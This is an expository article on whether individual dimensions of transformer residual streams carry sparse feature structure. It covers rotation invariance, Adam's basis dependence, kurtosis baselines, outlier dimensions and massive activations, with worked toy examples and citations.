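# Sparse Feature Structure in Individual Dimensions of Transformer Residual Streams

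## The residual stream and its dimensions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer, and it uses the final version to predict the next token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its length is the model's width, written $d$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from which later work takes this view of the transformer, puts the width at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

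Each entry of the residual stream vector is one dimension. Interpretability researchers usually study attention heads, MLP neurons, or directions that mix many dimensions, rather than single dimensions. Individual dimensions would have sparse feature structure if a few of them, taken one at a time, held much of the information about some concept or had much of the influence on some output.

### How layers update the vector

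The model begins by looking up a learned vector for the token at position $i$, its embedding $x_i^0$. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it, the first from an attention block and the second from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update of layer $l$ in two steps. With the normalization that modern models apply before each block, the steps are

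$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\big(\text{Norm}(X_{\le i}^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l\big(\text{Norm}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\big)$$

Here $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to position $i$. The attention block moves information between tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters the block. After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

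Since each block only adds to what is already there, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{(attention output)}^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{(MLP output)}^l$$

The same sum holds for each dimension. The final value of dimension 7 is the seventh entry of the embedding plus the seventh entry of every vector the blocks add. Elhage and colleagues compare dimensions to memory because whatever a block writes stays in place unless a later block writes its negative.

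### Heads, MLP neurons and dimensions

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. Head $h$ gives each token $j$ up to position $i$ a weight $a_{i,j}$ and computes

$$\text{head}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$. The matrix $W_V^h$ compresses this vector to a shorter one, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O^h$ expands the result back to length $d$. A head can therefore write only within a small subspace of the residual stream. That subspace need not line up with any particular 64 or 128 dimensions, however, and the vector that the head adds can have non-zero entries in all of them.

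An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. Each output of this function is the activation of one MLP neuron. If neuron $u$ has activation $n_u$ and output weights $w_u$, a vector of length $d$, the block adds $\sum_u n_u w_u$ to the stream. Each neuron thus adds a multiple of its fixed vector $w_u$ and changes every dimension in which $w_u$ is not zero.

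Suppose $d = 4$, one head adds $(1, 0, 2, -1)$, and one MLP neuron with activation 0.5 and output weights $(2, 4, 0, 2)$ adds half of those weights.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the head | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Added by the MLP neuron | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the residual stream | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Researchers who study heads or MLP neurons read this table by row, while those who study dimensions read it by column. The two readings can give quite different impressions of the same eight numbers. For example, both components write to dimension 4, but their contributions cancel, so its value does not change.

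In a real model the table has far more rows than columns, and each column collects contributions from a very large number of components. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues count 100 MLP neurons for every dimension by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer.

### Dimensions and directions

A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions. To read a direction $v$ from a vector $x$, one multiplies matching entries and adds the products, $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_dx_d$. A single dimension is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

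How many entries of a vector are non-zero depends on the axes one measures it against. Take the vector $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, which has one non-zero entry in the original basis. Now measure it along four other axes, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The reading along each new basis vector is $\tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$, so in the new basis the same vector is $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. Its length is still 4, but that length is now spread equally over four entries instead of sitting in one. In $d$ dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the axes has $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each entry, which is only 1/64 at $d = 4096$. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives $1/\sqrt{d}$ as roughly the share to expect if a model's basis is arbitrary.

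Whether a vector is concentrated in few dimensions depends on the basis. The basis here is the standard one, in which the model's weights are stored. There is reason to doubt that it should be special, because one could rotate every matrix that touches the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) accordingly describes the stream as having no rotational preference before training.

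### What papers mean by "neuron" and "channel"

The literature uses "neuron" and "dimension" inconsistently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for a value that has just passed through a nonlinearity, and use "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. Earlier work on language often uses "neuron" to mean a dimension. For example, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) studies "individual dimensions (neurons)" of learned vectors, and Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank the 768 "neurons" of each word's vector in a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer. Those 768 "neurons" are dimensions of the residual stream. A reader who took them for MLP neurons would misunderstand the experiment, because switching off an MLP neuron alters many dimensions at once.

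The term "channel" is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call the entire residual stream a "communication channel" between layers, whereas *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses "write channel" for a single dimension. Older papers also call the residual-stream vector at any layer an "embedding".

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

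A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", and a vector of $d$ numbers can represent more than $d$ features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented the features as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of any other feature that is active at the same time. Five directions cannot all lie along two axes, so superposition tends to spread features across more than one dimension.

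To separate such features, researchers train another network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of learned directions from a set much larger than $d$, and its training favours sums with few non-zero coefficients. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the result as a "sparsely activating, overcomplete basis". The coefficients are sparse, but an SAE direction can have non-zero entries in every dimension of the residual stream, so a sparse SAE decomposition does not show that the model's own dimensions are sparse.

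### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by changing its value and observing the output. In an ablation, they replace the value with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that replacing a value with zero can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, which makes the result harder to interpret.

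In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name. The researcher then copies an internal value from the first run into the second and measures how far the second run's output moves toward the first's. One can patch a whole residual-stream vector or a single dimension of it, leaving the other $d-1$ entries unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a failed patch does not prove a value irrelevant, since other pathways may do the same job.

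### Three senses of concentration

"The information is concentrated in dimension 7" can mean at least three things. The dimension's value may be much larger than those of other dimensions. A probe (a classifier trained on that value alone) may be able to decode a concept from it. Or the model may use the dimension, so that changing its value changes the output. A toy model of width four is enough to show that none of these implies another.

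In this example, the concept is the language of the preceding text, and the output is the logit of the French word "le" minus the logit of the English word "the". The toy model computes this difference as a weighted sum of the dimensions of its final vector, with fixed weights and no normalization.

| Dimension | Value on English text | Value on French text | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
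| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |

The output is −7 on English text and 13 on French text, so the model picks the right word in both.

A small dimension can reveal a feature that a much larger one does not. A threshold of 0.15 on dimension 2 identifies the language every time, even though that dimension is tiny. No probe could learn the language from dimension 1, which is a hundred times larger than any other dimension but has the same value in both languages.

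The size of a dimension's value also doesn't determine how much it affects the output. On English text, setting dimension 1 to zero leaves the output at −7, while setting dimension 3 to zero changes it to −10, even though dimension 3's value was only 0.3.

A probe on dimension 2 would identify the language perfectly, but ablating that dimension would change nothing, because the model gives it no weight. Dimension 3 affects the output but holds no information about language. Antverg and Belinkov make this distinction between "encoded" and "used" information for individual dimensions. They say that modifying the chosen dimensions should change the model's prediction with respect to the attribute in question and leave other things alone. In the toy model, only dimension 4 meets that standard. Copying its French value into the English run moves the output from −7 to 13.

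Dimension 3 also shows why a claim about whether the model uses a dimension has to specify the replacement value. Replacing its value with zero shifts the output by 3, but patching in the value from the French run has no effect because the two values are equal. A researcher could conclude from the first test that the dimension is important, and from the second that it is irrelevant to the choice between the two languages, and each conclusion would be correct for the replacement value tested.

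Real models normalize their vectors, which complicates the case of dimension 1. Suppose that the toy model first divided its vector by the root mean square of the entries, as Llama 2 and similar models do. On English text this divisor is about 25, almost entirely because of dimension 1, and the output shrinks to −0.28. With dimension 1 set to zero, the divisor falls to about 0.3 and the output changes to −23.7. Ablating a dimension can thus have a very large effect even if the output gives it no weight, because the dimension affects the divisor applied to all the others. This effect is unrelated to what the dimension encodes about language, and patching from the French run would again show no change in dimension 1.

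Sparse structure in a trained transformer can mean that a few dimensions account for the extreme values, for what a probe can recover about a concept, or for the change in an output. Each of these has to be measured separately. In each case, the number of dimensions means little without comparing it to the number of axes needed for the same result in a randomly rotated basis, and checking whether fewer heads, MLP neurons or learned directions would be enough.

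## Why no dimension should matter more than another, and why some do

One can rotate a transformer's weights without changing its behaviour, so no dimension should differ systematically from the others unless something in the model or its training favours particular axes. Some dimensions do differ in trained models, and researchers suspect that the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, causes this.

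### The rotation argument

Let $R$ be a $d \times d$ rotation matrix, which means that $RR^\top = I$, and replace every residual-stream vector $x$ with $xR$. A block reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$. If one also replaces $W_{\text{in}}$ with $R^\top W_{\text{in}}$, the block receives exactly the numbers it received before:

$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}}$$

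A block writes to the stream by adding $yW_{\text{out}}$, where $y$ is the result of its internal computation. If we replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}R$, the block adds $(yW_{\text{out}})R$, which is its old contribution in the new coordinates. The embedding also writes to the stream and the unembedding reads from it, so the same replacements work for them, and every logit is unchanged.

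In the earlier example, a rotation turned $(4,0,0,0)$ into $(2,2,2,2)$. Before the rotation, a block that reads only the first dimension has weights $(1,0,0,0)$ and computes 4. Rotating the weights in the same way gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the block now reads all four dimensions and still computes $\tfrac12(2+2+2+2) = 4$.

Normalization is applied to the stream before a matrix reads it, so it must also be compatible with rotation. RMSNorm, the method in most recent models, divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotation preserves length. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, states formally that jointly rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream leaves the transformer's function exactly unchanged.

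RMSNorm usually also multiplies each dimension by a learned scale, and these scales are defined in the standard basis. One can remove them without changing the function by multiplying each row of the next matrix by the corresponding scale. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it treats the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ differently from all others.

The argument does not extend to the inside of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and would give different results in a rotated basis. MLP neurons therefore form a natural set of axes, which the residual stream lacks.

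So far this shows only that every trained model has infinitely many rotated versions that behave identically. For training to be equally likely to produce any of them, two more conditions must hold. The initial weights must come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, as independent Gaussian values do. Rotating the initial weights must also lead the optimizer to the correspondingly rotated model. If both conditions hold, training is no more likely to align a feature with an axis than with any other direction, and we should see the $1/\sqrt{d}$ spread that Elhage and colleagues (2023) expect. If certain dimensions keep standing out, at least one of the conditions must be false.

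### How much a random direction concentrates by chance

A random direction does not spread its length evenly across dimensions, because some of its entries are large by chance. About half of its squared length should fall in an eighth of the dimensions, so that degree of concentration is not by itself evidence of sparse structure.

To draw a random direction, take $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers $z_1,\dots,z_d$ and rescale them to total length 1. The rescaling does not affect how the length divides among the entries. Now keep only the dimensions where $|z_i|$ exceeds a threshold $t$. When $d$ is large, the fraction of dimensions kept is $P(|z|>t)$, and their share of the squared length is

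$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[z^2\,\mathbf{1}_{|z|>t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]} = P(\chi^2_3 > t^2)$$

The right-hand side is a probability under the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom because of how the values are weighted. The density of $s = z^2$ is proportional to $s^{-1/2}e^{-s/2}$, which is the chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom. Weighting this density by $s$, each value's contribution to the squared length, gives $s^{1/2}e^{-s/2}$, the form for 3 degrees of freedom. Solving for $t$ at three different shares gives the baseline.

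| Share of squared length | Threshold $t$ | Share of dimensions | Dimensions at $d=768$ | Dimensions at $d=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.54 | 12.4% | 95 | 508 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 44.5% | 341 | 1,821 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 55.3% | 425 | 2,265 |

A direction should count as sparse only if its squared length is concentrated in fewer dimensions than a random direction's. In a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the largest 500 or so entries hold about half of the squared length, and the largest 1% hold about 8%. If 20 dimensions hold half, something has aligned the direction with the standard basis.

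These numbers apply to the squared length of a single vector. Some measures of influence instead multiply two vectors entry by entry. These products are more uneven by chance, so they need a separate baseline.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis condenses the unevenness of a vector into one number. For a vector $x$ whose entries have mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

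The fourth power makes extreme entries count heavily. For a standard Gaussian variable, the average of $z^4$ is 3 and the average of $z^2$ is 1, so the kurtosis is 3. Many papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

Elhage and colleagues expect a kurtosis of 3 when no basis is privileged. If each feature is a random direction, its entries look like Gaussian samples. A residual-stream vector is a sum of such features, each scaled by its strength, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis averaged over many tokens should be close to 3. A higher value indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because features that lie exactly along the axes would also give 3 if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution.

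A single dimension can produce a high kurtosis. Take a vector of width 1,280 in which 1,279 entries are standard Gaussian values and the last one is 20. Its kurtosis is about 74, although the Gaussian entries still account for more than three-quarters of its squared length. High kurtosis therefore shows that some values are extreme, but not whether a probe could read a concept from them or whether the model uses them.

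### The experiments of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah

Tim Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why such values should line up with single dimensions. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, and called any value above 6 in absolute size an outlier. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 dimensions with at least one outlier, or about 2 to 5% of the total. The number grew from earlier to later layers.

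The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3. When the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to them, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. This simple rotation control showed that the extreme values were specific to the standard basis. The researchers then looked for parts of the model or its training that could be sensitive to that basis.

They first tested LayerNorm, the one step in a standard transformer's forward pass that obviously depends on the basis. They trained a model with a version that works the same way in every rotated basis, because it does not subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per dimension. The model performed as well as the original and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not the cause.

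Another possible explanation was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. When a computer adds a very small number to a very large one, it loses digits of the small one. A model might avoid this by keeping features of different sizes in different dimensions, an idea the researchers attribute to Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein. To test it, they took the trained model with the modified normalization and multiplied every matrix that touches the residual stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation (a nat is a unit of prediction error) and rose on average by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The trained model therefore did not rely on the standard basis for precision, and the rotation argument held in practice.

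Rounding could still have mattered during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had a different rotation. Both performed essentially as well as the baseline.

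| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis just before an MLP's first matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Same basis as the stream |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Far above 3, much like the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

In exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model is the baseline in other coordinates, since each layer receives the same numbers as it would without the rotation. But the computer adds up the layers' outputs in a basis where no dimension is unusually large. If rounding in those sums had caused the outliers, they should have disappeared, but they came back when the vectors were rotated back to the basis in which the layers compute.

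When each layer has its own independent rotation, the layers share no common set of axes, and the outliers almost vanish. A single layer can produce only a weak preference for its own axes, so the strong effect seems to require many layers that share a basis. Because this model performed no worse, the researchers concluded that the privileged basis is more a side effect of training than something the transformer needs.

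This left Adam, the optimizer most researchers use to train transformers. Elhage and colleagues knew of no other operation in their setup that depended as strongly on the basis. But they inferred Adam's role by elimination. They did not train a model without Adam, and they said that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

### Why Adam depends on the basis

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight $i$: $m_i$ for its gradient and $v_i$ for the square of its gradient. It then changes the weight by

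$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

Suppose there are only two weights, and the first gradient is $(3,4)$. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for the short history, $m_i$ equals the gradient and $v_i$ equals its square, so the step is $-\eta(1,1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes $(5,0)$ and Adam's step becomes $-\eta(1,0)$, which is $-\eta(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. The slope is the same, but Adam moves the weights in a different direction. SGD's step, in the original coordinates, is $-\eta(3,4)$ in both cases.

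Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes the problem to Adam's squaring step. Squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, because the squared values stay the same apart from their order. But Adam does treat a feature that lies along one dimension differently from a feature that lies across many.

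Singh shows that several other popular optimizers, including RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor, also depend on the basis. SGD does not, with or without momentum, and neither do Muon and Shampoo, which transform the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes the matrix of accumulated gradients and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, an operation that commutes with rotation. "Scalar-Adam", a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number instead of a separate one for each weight, also passes Singh's test.

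Singh's experiments concern rotations inside attention heads and other products of two matrices, not rotations of the residual stream. An attention score depends only on the product of a head's query and key matrices, so rotating both together doesn't change the function. Singh created pairs of transformers that differed only by such a rotation. SGD and scalar-Adam kept each pair together. Adam separated them at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as a tiny random perturbation did, and by the end of training their query–key products had a relative difference of 56%. The same algebra applies to the residual stream, because rotating the stream also multiplies each weight matrix from one side.

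None of this explains why a few dimensions become so large. An optimizer that depends on the basis can favour certain axes without producing outliers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) suggest one way dimensions could acquire distinctive content. Adam scales the output weights of each MLP neuron separately for each dimension. If a dimension receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may take on their selectivity. They do not test this idea.

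### Training with other optimizers

Training the same model twice and changing only the optimizer tests the Adam explanation directly. On TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, a 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam develops outlier dimensions, and its excess kurtosis climbs above 100. With SGD and momentum, the same model's excess kurtosis stays close to 0 throughout training. The SGD model reaches the same loss, though it needs about 16 times as many steps, so poor training does not explain the missing outliers.

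This is much stronger evidence than the elimination argument, at least for one small model. It leaves open which part of Adam is responsible, since SGD lacks both the adaptive step size and the separate treatment of each weight. Scalar-Adam has an adaptive step size but doesn't treat each weight separately, so a comparison with it would help separate their effects. SGD is also too slow for the same test to be practical on large models, where the evidence comes from optimizers that are less sensitive to the basis but about as fast as Adam.

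*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He et al., 2024) tested optimizers such as SOAP, which builds on Shampoo. These optimizers rescale the gradient along axes they compute from the gradients, so the axes rotate with the gradients. They greatly reduced outlier features without slowing training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. A redesigned transformer block without normalization layers also reduced outlier features.

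The practical benefit appears when one stores a model's weights and activations as 8-bit integers. In one comparison, He and colleagues trained models with the architecture of OPT-125m, a small language model, in two ways. With a standard block and the Adam optimizer, conversion to 8 bits raised perplexity (lower means better prediction) from 16.00 to 63.4. With SOAP and the redesigned block, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. Because the optimizer and the block both changed, the comparison does not show how much SOAP contributed to the difference.

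The most striking result at larger scale has the same problem. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined three changes: Muon instead of Adam, an RMSNorm with a single scale, and an extra learned matrix for the embeddings. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, against 1,818.56 for standard models, with 2% training overhead. After conversion to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while one trained with Adam averaged 26.5. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, according to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), which cautions that the optimizer's contribution must be separated from that of the architectural changes. Still, the result shows that a billion-parameter model can train well without outlier dimensions.

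Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning has a much weaker effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning and found small differences in activation kurtosis. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other. Fine-tuning starts with whatever special dimensions the model developed in pretraining.

The kurtosis values in these studies are not directly comparable, because Elhage and colleagues compute kurtosis across the entries of each token's vector and then average over tokens, while He and colleagues compute it from the size of each dimension's activations. The results still point in the same direction. In pretraining, rotation-equivariant optimizers are associated with weaker outliers, and the small SGD experiment isolates the optimizer as the cause.

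Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, deliberately introduced a privileged direction inside each attention head, where the query and key vectors have their own rotational symmetry. They added untrained random numbers to each query and value vector, drawing new ones for every batch. The numbers for the queries had a fixed non-zero average, which gave each head its privileged direction.

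They trained 124-million-parameter models with four optimizers, running each condition twice and comparing the best validation losses. Adding a preferred axis lowered the loss for the three optimizers that at least roughly respect rotation: from 3.84 to 3.67 for SGD with momentum, from 3.49 to 3.33 for SOAP, and from 3.93 to 3.35 for Energy Conserving Descent, a method based on physical dynamics. For AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. This fits the idea that AdamW already has preferred axes and gains nothing from another, although two runs per condition are few.

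The models also learned to use the direction they were given. In models trained with Energy Conserving Descent, the key vectors of the best-aligned tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with this direction, compared with 0.49 in models without the intervention. In one head, the best-aligned tokens were sentence openers such as "Considering" and "Given", so the head could attend more to them. A direction that is special for reasons unrelated to language can thus acquire linguistic meaning during training. If the same happens in the residual stream, an axis that Adam favours could come to represent particular content.

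### How strongly the standard basis is preferred

Outlier dimensions are the most visible departure from the rotation argument, but they could be a small exception in a stream whose dimensions are otherwise arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues tested whether dimensions in general carry more recognizable information than random axes do. They analysed 12 language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

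For each dimension of a second model, they found the most strongly correlated dimension of the first model on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the first model's vectors. If dimensions were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 in the standard basis and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is small, but it was positive for all 12 pairs of models. They found the same pattern when they replaced the second model with brain recordings or with linguistic properties such as grammaticality.

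They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. In every case, it matched the target clearly better than the standard basis did, so the dimensions are only "partially canonical", meaning they are better than random axes but much worse than the best ones available.

This comparison is sensitive to very large values, because a random rotation mixes an outlier into every axis. The researchers left out the first token of each sentence after finding that its huge activations inflated their results. Large values at other positions could have a similar effect unless the dimensions are rescaled first, so the gap may be partly due to outliers.

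The gap grows during training. Across five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, it averaged 0.003 at initialization, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It reached 0.014 by the end of training, and most of the growth came late. The architecture therefore contributes little, as expected from the rotation argument. The timing is consistent with Adam causing the gap, but the experiment did not vary the optimizer.

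*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compares independently trained transformers, from two-layer models up to Pythia-70m, and finds that their residual streams differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. A single rotation fitted to one batch of activations was enough to transfer SAE features from one model to another without retraining. A perfectly uniform rotation would leave no correspondence between individual dimensions, but De Varda and colleagues find a slight one, even between two copies of Pythia-160M that differ only in their random seed. Both results can hold if the rotation is close to random and the remaining correspondence amounts to only a gap of about 0.02 in correlation. For most purposes, then, an individual dimension in one model has no counterpart in another.

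### Rotation as a practical tool

Engineers now routinely rotate trained models to run them with less memory. Quantization replaces a model's numbers with low-precision integers, and a 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values. The largest entry in a vector sets the spacing between those values, so one outlier can ruin the precision of all the other entries.

Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries contains one value of 60 and the rest are standard Gaussian. If the integers run from −7 to 7, each step must cover about 8.6 units, and practically every entry except the outlier rounds to zero. If we first apply a Hadamard rotation, whose matrix entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, the outlier contributes only $60/64 \approx 0.94$ to each entry. (The four axes in the earlier example form the Hadamard matrix for $d=4$.) The largest entry is then typically around 4.5, so a step of about 0.65 is enough.

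*QuaRot* (2024) applies this method to language models and builds the rotations into the weight matrices, which gives an equivalent network without outlier features. At 4 bits, this network keeps 99% of the original accuracy on zero-shot tasks, which have no worked examples in the prompt. At 6 and 8 bits, simple rounding causes no loss of accuracy. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues optimize the rotation itself to lower the kurtosis of the activations.

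*OffQ* (2026) notes that activations still have a large variance after the best existing rotations, which makes full 4-bit quantization unreliable. It uses a special Hadamard rotation to turn the outliers into constant offsets for groups of entries, and the integer format can absorb these offsets.

These methods confirm that large, useful trained transformers work just as well in a rotated basis, as Elhage and colleagues found with a small one. The original dimensions could still have encoded particular features. If dimension 7 encoded the language of a text before the rotation, the same information now lies along a direction that mixes thousands of dimensions, and the rotated weights read it from there. The model computes the same function, but anyone studying it one dimension at a time would no longer find the feature.

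### A privileged direction defined by the prediction

All the privileged dimensions discussed so far are fixed, so an outlier dimension has the same index for every input. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda proposes a different kind of privileged structure, defined relative to the prediction direction, which is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes whenever the prediction changes. If the model is about to predict "Paris", it is the vector for "Paris".

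Guda splits each residual-stream vector $h$ into four perpendicular parts. The first is its projection onto the prediction direction, $\hat{u}(\hat{u}\cdot h)$, where $\hat{u}$ has length 1. He subtracts this part and finds the directions along which the remainders vary most from prompt to prompt. He calls the component of $h$ along the few most variable directions D, the component along the next most variable directions S, and the rest, which spans about 99% of the dimensions, F.

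In 18 models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, the prediction direction lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. This is slightly more alignment than chance would produce, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always within a degree or two of 90. Guda nevertheless considers the angles striking, because they mean that most of the variation between prompts points away from the prediction. The effective dimensionality of D is more informative. On a set of short questions with one-token answers, it was about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models and did not grow with the width of the residual stream.

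Guda also scrambled each part while the models generated text, by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every step. Scrambling D changed the output by the first or second token on average, while scrambling a random set of 12 directions took about 23 tokens to have an effect. Guda reads this as evidence that structure near the prediction governs the immediate output. However, the method assigns the most variable directions to D, so scrambling D may act faster partly because it moves the vector further.

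These results concern the prediction direction, not single dimensions. Rotating the whole model rotates $h$ and $\hat{u}$ together, so their product $\hat{u}\cdot h$ stays the same, as do all the angles and variances in Guda's analysis. The prediction direction would also exist in a model trained with SGD, and it typically has non-zero weights in every dimension. A rotation control distinguishes the two kinds of privilege because it removes the extreme values in fixed dimensions but leaves the geometry around the prediction unchanged.

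## Dimensions with extreme values

The largest values in a residual stream follow two patterns. An outlier dimension has extreme values on most tokens. A massive activation is an even larger value in a fixed dimension, but at only a few tokens, usually including the first. The two tend to appear in different layers and affect the output in different ways.

### Telling outlier dimensions from massive activations

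Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, call a dimension an outlier if its median value is extreme, which means it must be extreme on at least half of the inputs. They gave each model 50,000 text fragments of 100 words, ranked the absolute values of all the dimensions in a layer, and counted the top 1% as extreme. In eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the last layer of each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120. This test is stricter than the one Elhage and colleagues (2023) used, which required only a single value above 6 anywhere in the batch.

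Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations in 2024. They found that a model typically has fewer than ten of these values, which are a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest and often occur at the first token, a period or a line break, according to the summary in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find the MLP that produces these values by checking that its largest output for the first token exceeds 100 and is more than ten times the median output.

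The choice of average determines which of the two a measurement finds. Consider a text of 100 tokens and three dimensions.

| | First token | Each other token | Median over tokens | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Dimension with a massive activation | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary dimension | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The median misses the massive activation completely. The mean flags both unusual dimensions but can't tell them apart.

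Not all papers keep the terms separate. Fahradyan and colleagues report "massive activations" on every token in the Pythia models, and similar results for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. By the definitions above, values that are large on every token belong to outlier dimensions. The distinction matters because the two hardly overlap in the models Macocco and colleagues studied. Most outlier dimensions in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers, and a published criterion for massive activations found none in the last layer.

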